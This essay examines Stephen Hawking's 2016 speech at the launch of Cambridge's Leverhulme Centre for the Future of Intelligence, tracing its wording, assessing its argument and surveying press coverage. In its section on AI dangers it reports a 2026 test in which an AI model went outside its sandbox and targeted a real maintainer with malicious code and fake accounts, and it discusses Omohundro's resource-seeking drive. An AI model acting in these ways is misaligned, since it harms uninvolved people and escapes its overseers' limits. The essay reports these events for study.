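# Stephen Hawking's 2016 speech at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

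## The launch, and where Hawking's words came from

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a new research centre in Cambridge, with a speech of about 410 words. He told the audience that the rise of powerful artificial intelligence would prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". The University of Cambridge's press office took its headline from that sentence, and *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* is still the main published source for the text of the speech.

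Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical cosmologist who held Isaac Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge from 1979 to 2009. In 1974 he showed that black holes should give off radiation, which Physics Today's *Stephen Hawking (1942–2018)* (2018) counts among his most famous results. He had long since lost his voice to motor neurone disease, and spoke through a computer that was as familiar to the public as his face.

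### From CSER to CFI

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who said he spent much of his time trying to get people to worry about AI. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) describes how Price later brought Tallinn together with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and the three agreed to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. CSER's website went up in June 2012, and under Rees's influence the centre soon covered synthetic biology and runaway climate change as well as AI.

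In its first years, CSER was a network of advisers with hardly any staff. Price told Hebden that the founders had picked extremely well-respected people for the advisory board "to counter any perception of flakiness". Hawking was one of them. When he died, CSER thanked him in its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018) for the support that helped get the centre "off the ground between 2011 and 2015".

CFI came out of CSER. On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had given it £10 million for a centre to study the opportunities and challenges of AI, in collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Price was to direct it, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, did much of the work on the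 proposal, with colleagues there and at CRASSH, the university's centre for research in the humanities and social sciences.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, reported that the funding would last ten years. Nick Bostrom would lead the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and about ten postdoctoral posts would open across the four universities and elsewhere. CFI would be separate from CSER, and its remit would extend beyond catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) to include problems of the present decade, such as autonomous weapons.

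### The evening and the speech

The launch took place in the David Attenborough building on the New Museums Site in central Cambridge. The centre had opened two days earlier, on the Monday, according to Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility*. Ghahramani introduced Hawking. Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, a pioneer of AI research and a member of CFI's advisory board, also spoke. While Hawking talked about what strong AI systems might do, Boden feared that people would trust weak ones too much, and warned that AI "has limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use".

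CFI began with seven projects, planned for a first phase of three years. Six covered responsible innovation, how far states might regulate autonomous weapons, the different kinds of intelligence, AI systems as agents and persons, trust and transparency, and how science and value bear on intelligence in the future. The seventh, on value alignment, was the closest to the darker part of Hawking's speech. CFI's executive director, the philosopher and former diplomat Stephen Cave, described it to Guihaire (2016), in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, as the question of how to give AI systems goals "aligned with human values".

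The transcript, which CFI also published beside its recording as Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, runs to eight short paragraphs.

Hawking opens by joking that people spend a great deal of time on history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it is a welcome change that some will now study the future of intelligence.

The second paragraph credits human intelligence with everything civilisation has achieved, from mastering fire and growing food to understanding the cosmos.

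In the third, Hawking makes his only theoretical argument. He sees "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and concludes that computers can in theory match and exceed human intelligence.

The fourth describes the field in 2016. Research is moving fast and attracting a lot of money. Self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go are early signs of progress, and the coming decades will surely surpass them.

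Hawking describes the benefits of AI in the fifth of the speech's eight paragraphs, which is also the longest. He says AI might amplify human minds, help repair some of the damage that industrialisation did to nature, and end disease and poverty. He adds that success in creating it "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation".

The sixth paragraph, about sixty-five words long, describes the dangers. Hawking says that creating AI could also be the last event in the history of our civilisation, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". He lists powerful autonomous weapons, new ways "for the few to oppress the many" and great economic disruption. He ends by saying that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours.

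Hawking then says that powerful AI will prove either the best or the worst thing in human history, and adds, "We do not yet know which." He recalls that in 2014 "I and a few others" called for more research in the area, and says, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

The last paragraph calls the centre's research crucial to the future of civilisation and of the species, and wishes the researchers luck.

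### The wording, 2014 to 2016

Much of this dated from April 2014, when Hawking wrote a short article for the Huffington Post with Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It appeared on the weekend the film *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas, and a blogger later reposted it as *Beware of Super Machines* (HuffPost, 2014). They warned that humanity is facing "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" while few people do serious research on the matter. The Independent ran a lightly edited version on 1 May, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which is the one people usually cite.

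The "biggest event" and "the last" lines come from a 2014 piece in which Hawking and colleagues wrote that "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history" and "Unfortunately, it might also be the last". That piece also includes the sentence about AI research "now progressing rapidly" and the example of self-driving cars, but it mentions the television quiz *Jeopardy!* where the speech mentions Go.

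Hawking's most quoted remark from the period between the article and the speech is much bleaker than either. In December 2014 a BBC interviewer asked about the new software that helped him to write and speak, which used a basic form of AI. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he replied, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said that such a system would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He didn't mention a best case in that answer, although he told the BBC that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful.

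A month later, in January 2015, Hawking signed a more balanced open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark had helped to found, had circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at the outset, many of them AI researchers. The letter called for work on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", and it repeated much of the 2014 article's passage on benefits in more guarded words. The article had put the end of "war, disease, and poverty" high on anyone's list, while the letter mentioned only disease and poverty and called their eradication "not unfathomable". Hawking's speech also leaves out war, so the letter may well have been the model for that passage.

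In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A recent graduate in AI asked whether the warnings concerned current systems or the distant future. Hawking said they concerned the distant future. He said researchers did not agree on how long it would take to develop human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. But when it did arrive, he said, it was "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Two months later the university included this answer in its announcement of the grant.

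On the morning of 18 October, the day before the speech, the University of Cambridge (2016) published a notice quoting Hawking. The quotation included his best-or-worst sentence.

| Date | Source | Best or worst | Related lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | HuffPost | "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and "might also be the last" |
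| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and colleagues, in the Independent | "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" | The same |
| October 2015 | Tegmark, reprinting Hawking's Reddit answers | "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | None |
| 3 December 2015 | University of Cambridge, announcing the grant | The Reddit wording, unchanged | "the biggest event in human history", credited to Russell |
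| 18 October 2016 | University of Cambridge, advance notice | "will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | CFI's research "will be crucial" |
| 19 October 2016 | Hawking, the speech | "will be either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity" | AI "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation"; CFI's research "is crucial" |

The claim became stronger at each stage, from "potentially" to "likely" to "will". Something that is potentially the best or the worst thing in history may also turn out to be neither. By October 2015 Hawking thought a middling result unlikely, and a year later the words "will" and "either" together ruled one out. The subject also became less specific. The Reddit answer was about human-level AI and beyond, and was conditional on such AI having arrived. The speech refers to "powerful AI", which Hawking does not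 define.

The speech also softened one of the article's claims. In the 2014 article, success in creating AI "would be" the biggest event in human history, but in the 2016 speech it only "could be". Hawking didn't explain either change in the speech, and he may not have weighed every auxiliary verb when trimming old sentences for a short address. The university did, however, choose the most certain sentence to send out in advance.

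The change from "will be crucial" to "is crucial" is smaller and a little odd. The future tense fitted the facts better, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected most of CFI's research posts to begin in April 2017, six months after the launch.

The speech omits two substantive points that Hawking and his colleagues had made in the article. The first was an explanation of how machines might get beyond human control, in which a system more intelligent than its designers could repeatedly improve its own design. They took this idea from the mathematician Irving Good. The second was that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. The speech instead mentions the oppression of the many by the few and a machine with a will of its own, neither of which appears in the article.

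It is also uncertain whether Hawking came up with the contrast between best and worst. Four people signed the article, and *Cosmic Quest*, an interview with Tegmark in The Humanist, reported in its introduction that Tegmark had "rallied" Hawking and the others. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for the public, similarly says that a technological singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) might be "the best or worst thing ever to happen", but to "life as we know it" rather than to humanity. From the Reddit answers onward, however, the article's sentence appeared under Hawking's name alone.

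### "Someone was listening"

The call for research that Hawking recalled at the launch was almost certainly the article of April and May 2014. The year matches, and "a few others" fits its three co-signatories much better than the more than 150 people who signed the letter of January 2015. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice of 6 May also described the article as "a call for more research on the possible risks of Artificial Intelligence". The article itself makes that call less directly. It complains that little serious research is done outside a handful of non-profit institutes, and urges everyone to ask what they can do to improve the odds.

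CSER was the first of the four institutes on that list; the others were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. According to the same Cambridge notice, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board. Hawking therefore already knew the "someone" who listened. CSER, which he advised and had named in print as one of the few bodies doing the work, wrote the proposal for the new centre, and Russell, who had signed the article with him, was to run the centre's Berkeley branch. The remark was a pleasantry, and the audience probably didn't take it as an account of how the grant came about.

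The Leverhulme Trust, which had the £10 million, was the one listener not already part of this circle. It did not set out to fund research on AI. According to Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog by a research manager at another university, the Trust announced its competition for new centres on 10 December 2014, eight days after Hawking's BBC interview. Nothing suggests the timing was more than a coincidence. The call in the Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) did not specify a subject. It offered up to £10 million over ten years for bold, "disruptive" work across disciplines on a topic of significance to contemporary societies, and it allowed each university one bid.

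Because of that last rule, groups had to compete within their own university before it could apply to the Trust. At Fundermental's university, ten groups submitted proposals, and the panel had to reject nine with little guidance beyond what the blogger called the Trust's "gnomic pronouncements". Cambridge faced the same limit, so the AI proposal had to be its only entry. Four centres won funding in the first round. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) reported that the other three were for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield.

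They may still have helped. The call favoured emerging topics that had not yet found a home, and the 2014 article, signed by four well-known people, had described the risks of AI as such a topic. In April 2015, while CSER had what Hebden described as major grants "in the works", Price said that AI risk had become much more of a mainstream subject in two years, and gave CSER part of the credit. He was not a neutral judge of CSER's influence, but the board of eminent advisers had been put together to help bring about this change, and Hawking was its most famous member.

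Ó hÉigeartaigh was more sceptical about how much fame helped with funding. He told Hebden that people imagined a centre with famous names would simply get money from its university, but "that's not what happens". CSER had to raise its funds from grants and individual donors, and by the spring of 2015 it had enough for three postdoctoral researchers.

No published account gives the assessors' reasons for choosing CFI. The Trust's notice of the award describes the centre in one sentence, as a new field of research on the long-term impacts of AI, and does not mention Hawking. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price's later short history of the centre for other philosophers of science, does not mention him either. The university quoted Hawking in December 2015, but the Trust had already made its decision. The closest thing to an acknowledgement from someone who worked on the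 bid is Ó hÉigeartaigh's post from that day. In it he thanks the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Elon Musk, who had put $10 million into a separate AI safety grants programme, and says that CFI would build on the agenda of the Puerto Rico conference. Hawking's part in that agenda was signing the open letter.

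## What the speech argues, and whether the argument holds

A launch speech is not a proof, and Hawking did not offer one. But under the jokes and the good wishes there is an argument in five steps:

1. There is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it.
2. AI research is progressing rapidly, and the coming decades will bring much more.
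3. Besides its benefits, AI will bring autonomous weapons, new means of oppression and economic disruption, and it could develop a will that conflicts with ours.
4. Powerful AI will turn out to be either the best thing that has ever happened to us or the worst.
5. Research on the subject is therefore crucial, and so is the research at CFI.

### From matching the brain to exceeding it

Hawking says "it therefore follows" that computers can emulate human intelligence and exceed it. His premise, that brains and computers can achieve the same things, supports only the claim that computers can match us. Read strictly, it even rules out their exceeding us, since a machine that could do more than any brain would differ from a brain in what it can achieve. Hawking must have meant that there is no difference in kind, which leaves room for a difference of degree. He then needs the further premise that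 the limits on a brain's speed and memory don't apply to machines.

Hawking did not explain why machines might exceed human intelligence, but the University of Cambridge did in the press release that included the transcript. It said that machines free of "limited memory and slow biochemical processing speeds" may become more intelligent than people. Nine days later, Price (2016) made the same point in *We need the best of human intelligence*, noting that a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, while a machine has neither restriction. Hawking's claim is about achievement, so it hardly matters whether more speed and memory amount to more intelligence. A machine that does a year's research in a day has outdone the researcher either way.

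Hawking had also addressed a cruder objection, that nothing can be cleverer than its maker. In the Reddit answers that Tegmark reprinted, he pointed out that humans evolved from less intelligent apes and that Einstein was smarter than his parents.

The best-known objection to the first half of the inference comes from Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist and early collaborator of Hawking's. Penrose holds that human mathematical thought is not computation, so no computer could fully reproduce it. Hawking had known the argument for about twenty years when he gave the speech. *On being 'dead-alive'*, a 1997 review in Times Higher Education, lists Hawking among the commentators in the book of Penrose's 1995 Tanner Lectures.

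The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. Gödel showed that for any formal system that is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a certain mathematician's reasoning. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths. F is therefore sound too, and hence consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. She has established a truth that F cannot prove, so F does not capture all her reasoning. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures it.

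IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* calls Penrose's version the most persuasive argument of its type but still judges it unsuccessful. The weak step is the claim that the mathematician knows she is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency, so if she were such a system, she could not prove hers. She can prove only that if the formal system F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove that too, so she has no advantage over it.

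Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* adds a different reply. The philosopher John Lucas, who published an earlier form of the argument in 1961, explained how to treat any machine as a formal system, with its starting state as the axioms and its rules of change as the rules of inference. The theorems of that system are the machine's later states, not statements of arithmetic, and the steps between them need not resemble the steps of any proof. A limit on what the low-level system can derive therefore doesn't limit which mathematical sentences the machine, or the brain, ends up asserting.

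John Searle's Chinese Room, another famous objection to thinking machines, does not refute Hawking's claim. In 1980 Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up which symbols to send back, and a native speaker would accept his answers. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He may be right, but his story assumes that the answers are good. Hawking's claim was about what a computer can achieve, and finding a cure would be an achievement even if the machine did not understand medicine.

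A lack of understanding would matter if it affected a program's results, and Boden thought it did. She told the British Academy Review in 2018 that programs "don't understand any of the language that they use", and she doubted that any system then could find the words to describe a goal David Beckham once scored from inside his own half. Her objection can be tested, unlike Searle's, because it predicts a failure that people can observe.

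### How fast, and for how long

Boden granted that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, but she doubted that it would happen soon. Chace, in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, reports that at CSER she stressed that artificial general intelligence (another name for human-level AI) was feasible in principle, but told her audience that anyone who expected it within a century would be disappointed. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking*, at the centre's launch she was less convinced than Hawking that AI was advancing at breakneck speed, and she was not worried about imminent extinction. She said she was "scared" of the enthusiasm in Japan for robots that look after the old and the sick.

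A year later she was blunter. O'Connell (2017), in *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, reports that she doubted human-level AI would arrive this century and called a date of 2030 "nonsense in my humble opinion". She said people did not realise "how rich and subtle human thinking is". She imagined a robot nanny watching *Bambi* with a child when Bambi's mother is shot, and asked what the robot could possibly say.

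Many specialists shared her caution. BioEdge reports a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in which 92% of the AI researchers who answered put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Price wrote in the same month as the speech that most specialists thought human-level AI more likely than not within the century. These views are compatible, since superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI and a century is a long time. Hawking's own evidence was thin, consisting of self-driving cars, a program's win at Go and a lot of investment. In 2016 a sceptic could fairly reply that winning at Go didn't show that a program could do anything else.

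Hawking's forecast for "the coming decades" has nevertheless come true after only one. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large family of optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, found that the AI's proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists had been using. When Aaronson wrote, almost no human had understood any of the proofs.

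Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

These results also limit the force of Penrose's objection. A proof in Lean is a derivation inside a formal system, so Gödel's limit did not prevent these proofs. If human mathematicians have an insight that no computer can have, computers did not need it to settle questions that had defeated humans.

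In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have named solved mathematical problems and AI agents escaping containment as the signs that it was time to panic. Now, he writes, "the wild prophecies have come true". He sees the first signs of this in AlphaGo, the program behind Hawking's example of Go.

Part of Boden's argument still holds. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line, and no comparable check exists for consoling a child. A machine could therefore prove every open conjecture and still be bad at looking after children. But 2030 no longer sounds absurd, and her timescale of a century looks much too long.

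### Four dangers, and whether one of them needs a will

Hawking lists his four dangers in three sentences without sorting them. Autonomous weapons and the oppression of the many by the few are cases of misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. Economic disruption can result from ordinary commerce, without bad intentions. In 2015 Hawking had said that everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

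An AI with a "will of its own" is a different kind of danger, loss of control, in which the AI does the harm and its makers cannot stop it. Of the four dangers, this one depends most on the claim that machines can exceed us. Weapons and surveillance can do enormous damage even if machines remain less intelligent than people. A critic can therefore reject this danger and still accept the others, as the robot ethicist Alan Winfield did in the BBC's *Prof Winfield* (2017). He called a robot takeover "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said that people should worry about jobs, weapons, and standards for driverless cars and medical AI.

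Boden rejected the idea outright. She said in 2018 that robots will not take over, partly because they will not be intelligent enough and partly because "they won't want to. They don't want anything". This is a fair objection to the wording of the speech, but not to what Hawking had said a year before the speech. When a teacher complained on Reddit that the media presented his view as a belief in "evil AI", Hawking agreed that they often got it wrong and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and if those goals were not aligned with ours, we would be in trouble. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme and is flooded by an engineer who has nothing against ants.

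He also explained why such a system might resist its makers. A designed machine, unlike an evolved animal, could have any goal. But following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Hawking argued that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it survives and has more resources. A sufficiently intelligent system would therefore probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a means to its other goals. This could happen even if nobody built that drive in and the machine had no desires in the sense Boden had in mind.

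So a system can be dangerous without a will if it pursues an objective effectively, the objective differs from what people want, and people fail to notice or cannot intervene. Boden conceded the second condition when she immediately added that machines "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". The remaining dispute is whether a machine could become capable enough for the last condition to hold. The 2015 explanation is longer than the phrase in the speech, but much better.

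A case from 2026 fits the earlier explanation closely. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic (AISI, 2026). The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it went outside the network and targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

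In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the code, added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real, and let the model continue with simulated tools. When they separately asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. In the runs with simulated tools, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials with all sixteen additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

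People gave Mythos 5 its goal, and it pursued that goal past limits it could state correctly when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion helps finish the task, though they call their evidence indirect. The case shows that an AI system does not need malice, a goal of its own or superintelligence to do unsanctioned things to strangers while carrying out an ordinary assignment.

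The case does not show a machine that people could not stop. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and investigated. The testers had also asked for hacking, with internet access and some safety filters off, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "deliberately permissive". The follow-up covered only cybersecurity tasks, and the case shows no sign of the drive to survive that Hawking took from Omohundro.

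### Best or worst

The fourth step is false as Hawking worded it, because the benefits and dangers he lists could occur together. AI could end disease and poverty, and also give a small group the means to rule everyone else permanently. Both outcomes come from the speech, and nothing in it makes them incompatible. It would be odd to rank this future with extinction as "worst", since its subjects would be healthier and better fed than any people before them, even though one could argue that permanent tyranny is a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

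Many outcomes between the best and the worst are also possible. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Hawking put the rise of AI on a par with the industrial revolution. In the transcript he only refers to industrialisation as the last technological revolution, but the comparison is useful. Industrialisation made many people richer and did the damage to nature that Hawking hoped AI would help undo. Few historians would call it the best or the worst thing ever to happen. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson pictures AI taking over much of the work that people now do. He admits that something would be lost, but says he would accept such a future "in a heartbeat", although it might not be the best imaginable.

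That last example weakens the argument less than it seems to. To be the best thing that ever happened, AI only has to do more good than anything so far, such as farming or vaccines, and it might do that even in a future well short of ideal. Being the worst is harder than it sounds, because history includes the Black Death and two world wars. The outcomes in between range from a disappointing technology to a very good one that also does serious harm.

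Hawking's point holds if he meant that the stakes are high in both directions. In his Reddit answer he had concluded that there is "huge value in getting it right". That conclusion supports research even if neither extreme is certain, because it requires only that both be possible. Let *B* be the value of the best outcome and *W* that of the worst, and suppose that some piece of work moves a probability of *d* from the worst to the best. The expected gain is *d* × (*B* − *W*). If middling outcomes have a 90% chance and each extreme only 5%, moving one percentage point is still worth a hundredth of the difference in value between a flourishing civilisation and none.

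### Is the research crucial?

The argument does depend on *d* being greater than zero. High stakes make research crucial only if research can change the outcome, and Hawking leaves that premise unstated. The premise would be false if the outcome were already fixed, or if researchers could learn nothing useful in time.

The case against it was quite strong in 2016. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said in 2015 that proposing specific safeguards for human-level AI was like trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Littman thought that raising awareness was fine, but that safety work needs a context, which was still "absurdly speculative". Other critics compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

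Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are not neutral, since they treat most such scepticism as a mistake and Yampolskiy works on AI safety, but their main reply is sound. Nobody knows whether safety methods will take less time to develop than the machines, so a long wait for AI is no reason to delay. Hawking had made the same point on Reddit, where he said the work might take decades and it would be better to begin now than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". Against the Mars comparison, they cite a rejoinder that people are already spending heavily on getting there, and that a better comparison is planning to move to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

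By 2026 the AI systems that Littman had compared to cars existed, and researchers could test safety measures on them. The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5, but it found that such reasoning had become rarer across its models over time and suspected that changes in training were responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues found that later Anthropic models attacked less, and that one of them, Opus 5.5, did not continue the attack at all when they replayed the incident. These models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not say whether the models had become safer or better at recognising a test.

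This kind of work is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. Research is a weaker remedy for misuse, because a government that wants autonomous weapons or total surveillance may understand the risks and go ahead anyway. CFI's project on regulating weapons could supply arguments and draft rules, but others would have to adopt and enforce them.

The claim that *this centre's* research is crucial is stronger still, and nothing in the speech supports it, though it is the kind of thing a guest of honour says at an opening. If it were true, the future of the species would depend partly on £10 million spent over ten years, in a field where, as Hawking had just said, "enormous levels of investment" were going into the technology itself. Other institutes were already working on the same problems.

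The more modest claim, that the research was worth doing, depends very little on the speech's earlier claims. Boden did not expect superintelligence in the 21st century, or an AI takeover at any time. But she sat on CFI's advisory board, and said in her statement for the launch that the centre aimed to pre-empt the dangers of AI "by guiding AI development in human-friendly ways".

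## How the press reported the speech

A week after the launch, Ghahramani's research group described the speech as "widely reported" (University of Cambridge, *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre*, 2016). Outlets in at least six countries had covered it, and their headlines disagreed about what Hawking had said.

### Fifteen headlines

Of fifteen reports from October 2016, six had headlines that mentioned only the danger. The Independent wrote in its headline that AI "could be the greatest disaster in human history". The NZ Herald and the Press Trust of India used nearly the same headline, and Business Standard ran the Press Trust's report as *AI may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016). Neither Hawking nor the university's press office had used the word "disaster". RT's headline was *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking*, though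 Hawking had not mentioned robots. The other two were International Business Times UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* and Shortlist's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen*, with "Run for the hills" underneath.

Three headlines included both possibilities from Hawking's statement that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC asked "will AI kill or save humankind?", TechRadar borrowed Dickens's line about the best and the worst of times, and the American edition of International Business Times also mentioned both outcomes.

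Four reports led with the new centre or with Hawking's uncertainty about AI. Guihaire, reporting for the French agency AFP, led with the opening of a research hub. City AM, a London business paper, and Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* (2016) led with Hawking's remark that the research was crucial. VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* led with his uncertainty.

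The remaining two fit none of these groups. ScienceAlert, an Australian site, used the joke about "the history of stupidity", and Futurism used the line about the biggest event in the history of civilisation.

| The headline led on | Reports | Outlets, with the date where the page gives one |
|---|---|---|
| The danger alone | 6 | UK: Independent, International Business Times UK, RT (20 October), Shortlist (20 October). India: Business Standard (20 October). New Zealand: NZ Herald |
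| Both best and worst | 3 | UK: BBC, TechRadar. US: International Business Times |
| The centre, or Hawking's uncertainty | 4 | France: Guihaire (19 October). UK: City AM. India: Business Insider India (20 October). US: VICE News |
| Something else | 2 | Australia: ScienceAlert. US: Futurism |

The fifteen reports are not a random sample, as all are in English and still online. Including four specialist titles would also lower the share of headlines about the danger alone, from six in fifteen to six in nineteen. Silicon UK kept both halves, AI Business followed "Greatest Disaster" with "But There is an Alternative", and PACE Today's *Stephen Hawking warns about AI; welcomes new research centre* mentioned both the warning and the centre. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, printed the entire speech in The Long and Short as *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016).

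The articles were much fairer than the headlines. Twelve of the fifteen quoted both halves of Hawking's best-or-worst sentence, including five of the six with gloomy headlines. The sixth, from the Press Trust of India, quoted only "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" and paraphrased the benefits.

The BBC presented the speech in several ways. The headline on Cellan-Jones's article mentioned both outcomes, but the caption on the video inside it was "AI could be the worst thing for humanity", in quotation marks, although Hawking never said those words. The BBC also published the clip on a separate page, *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*, with the full sentence below the heading.

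### What the reporters worked from

Journalists could quote the best-or-worst sentence without attending the speech, because the university had sent it out the day before. AFP used it in a story written before Hawking spoke, which Business Standard ran under the headline *British artificial intelligence hub opens*. Guihaire's later AFP report left the sentence out, perhaps because the agency had already used it. An Indian reader of Business Standard could therefore have seen a calm headline about a research centre on the day of the launch and one about humanity's greatest disaster the next day.

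On the evening of the speech, the University of Cambridge published a press release with the full transcript beneath it. In the opening line, the press office wrote that AI could end poverty and disease or bring on "the end of human civilisation as we know it", and attributed this to Hawking's speech. The line leaves out Hawking's condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", which is the reason for having a research centre. The condition appears in a quotation further down.

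The press office also rearranged what Hawking said. In the speech, he describes all the benefits before any of the dangers. The release quotes him first on autonomous weapons and oppression, then on the hope of repairing the damage to nature. Near the end, it joins his examples of progress to the best-or-worst sentence and his praise for the centre, as though he had said them consecutively. It also quotes him as saying that a "computer game" had won at Go, where he had said a computer.

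City AM reprinted the first block of quotations in the same order as the press release. PACE Today copied a smaller change, "will either be" instead of "will be either". Futurism repeated the press office's paraphrase, a comparison with the industrial revolution, but dated that revolution to "the previous century".

The press office's release left out Hawking's warnings that AI could disrupt the economy and develop a will of its own, but ten of the fifteen reports included the warning about AI's will. Their writers must have read as far as the transcript, listened to the speech, or copied someone who had.

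Many outlets copied from others. Business Insider India, TechRadar and the Press Trust of India all credited the Guardian. The NZ Herald took its text from the Telegraph, as the passage reproduced in Picciano's *Stephen Hawking Issues Warning About Artificial Intelligence!* shows. The fifteen reports are therefore fewer than fifteen independent accounts of the evening, and an error made in one London newsroom could appear on the other side of the world by the next day.

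### Small changes to the words

One such slip was dropping "yet" from "We do not yet know which". Four of the fifteen reports printed this sentence correctly. Four others, in the NZ Herald, TechRadar and both editions of International Business Times, printed "We do not know which", and the other seven omitted the sentence. The word matters because it implies that research might provide the answer, and Hawking's next sentence, which began "That is why", recalled his call for more research. Without "yet", he seems resigned to not knowing, and TechRadar described him as sitting on the fence.

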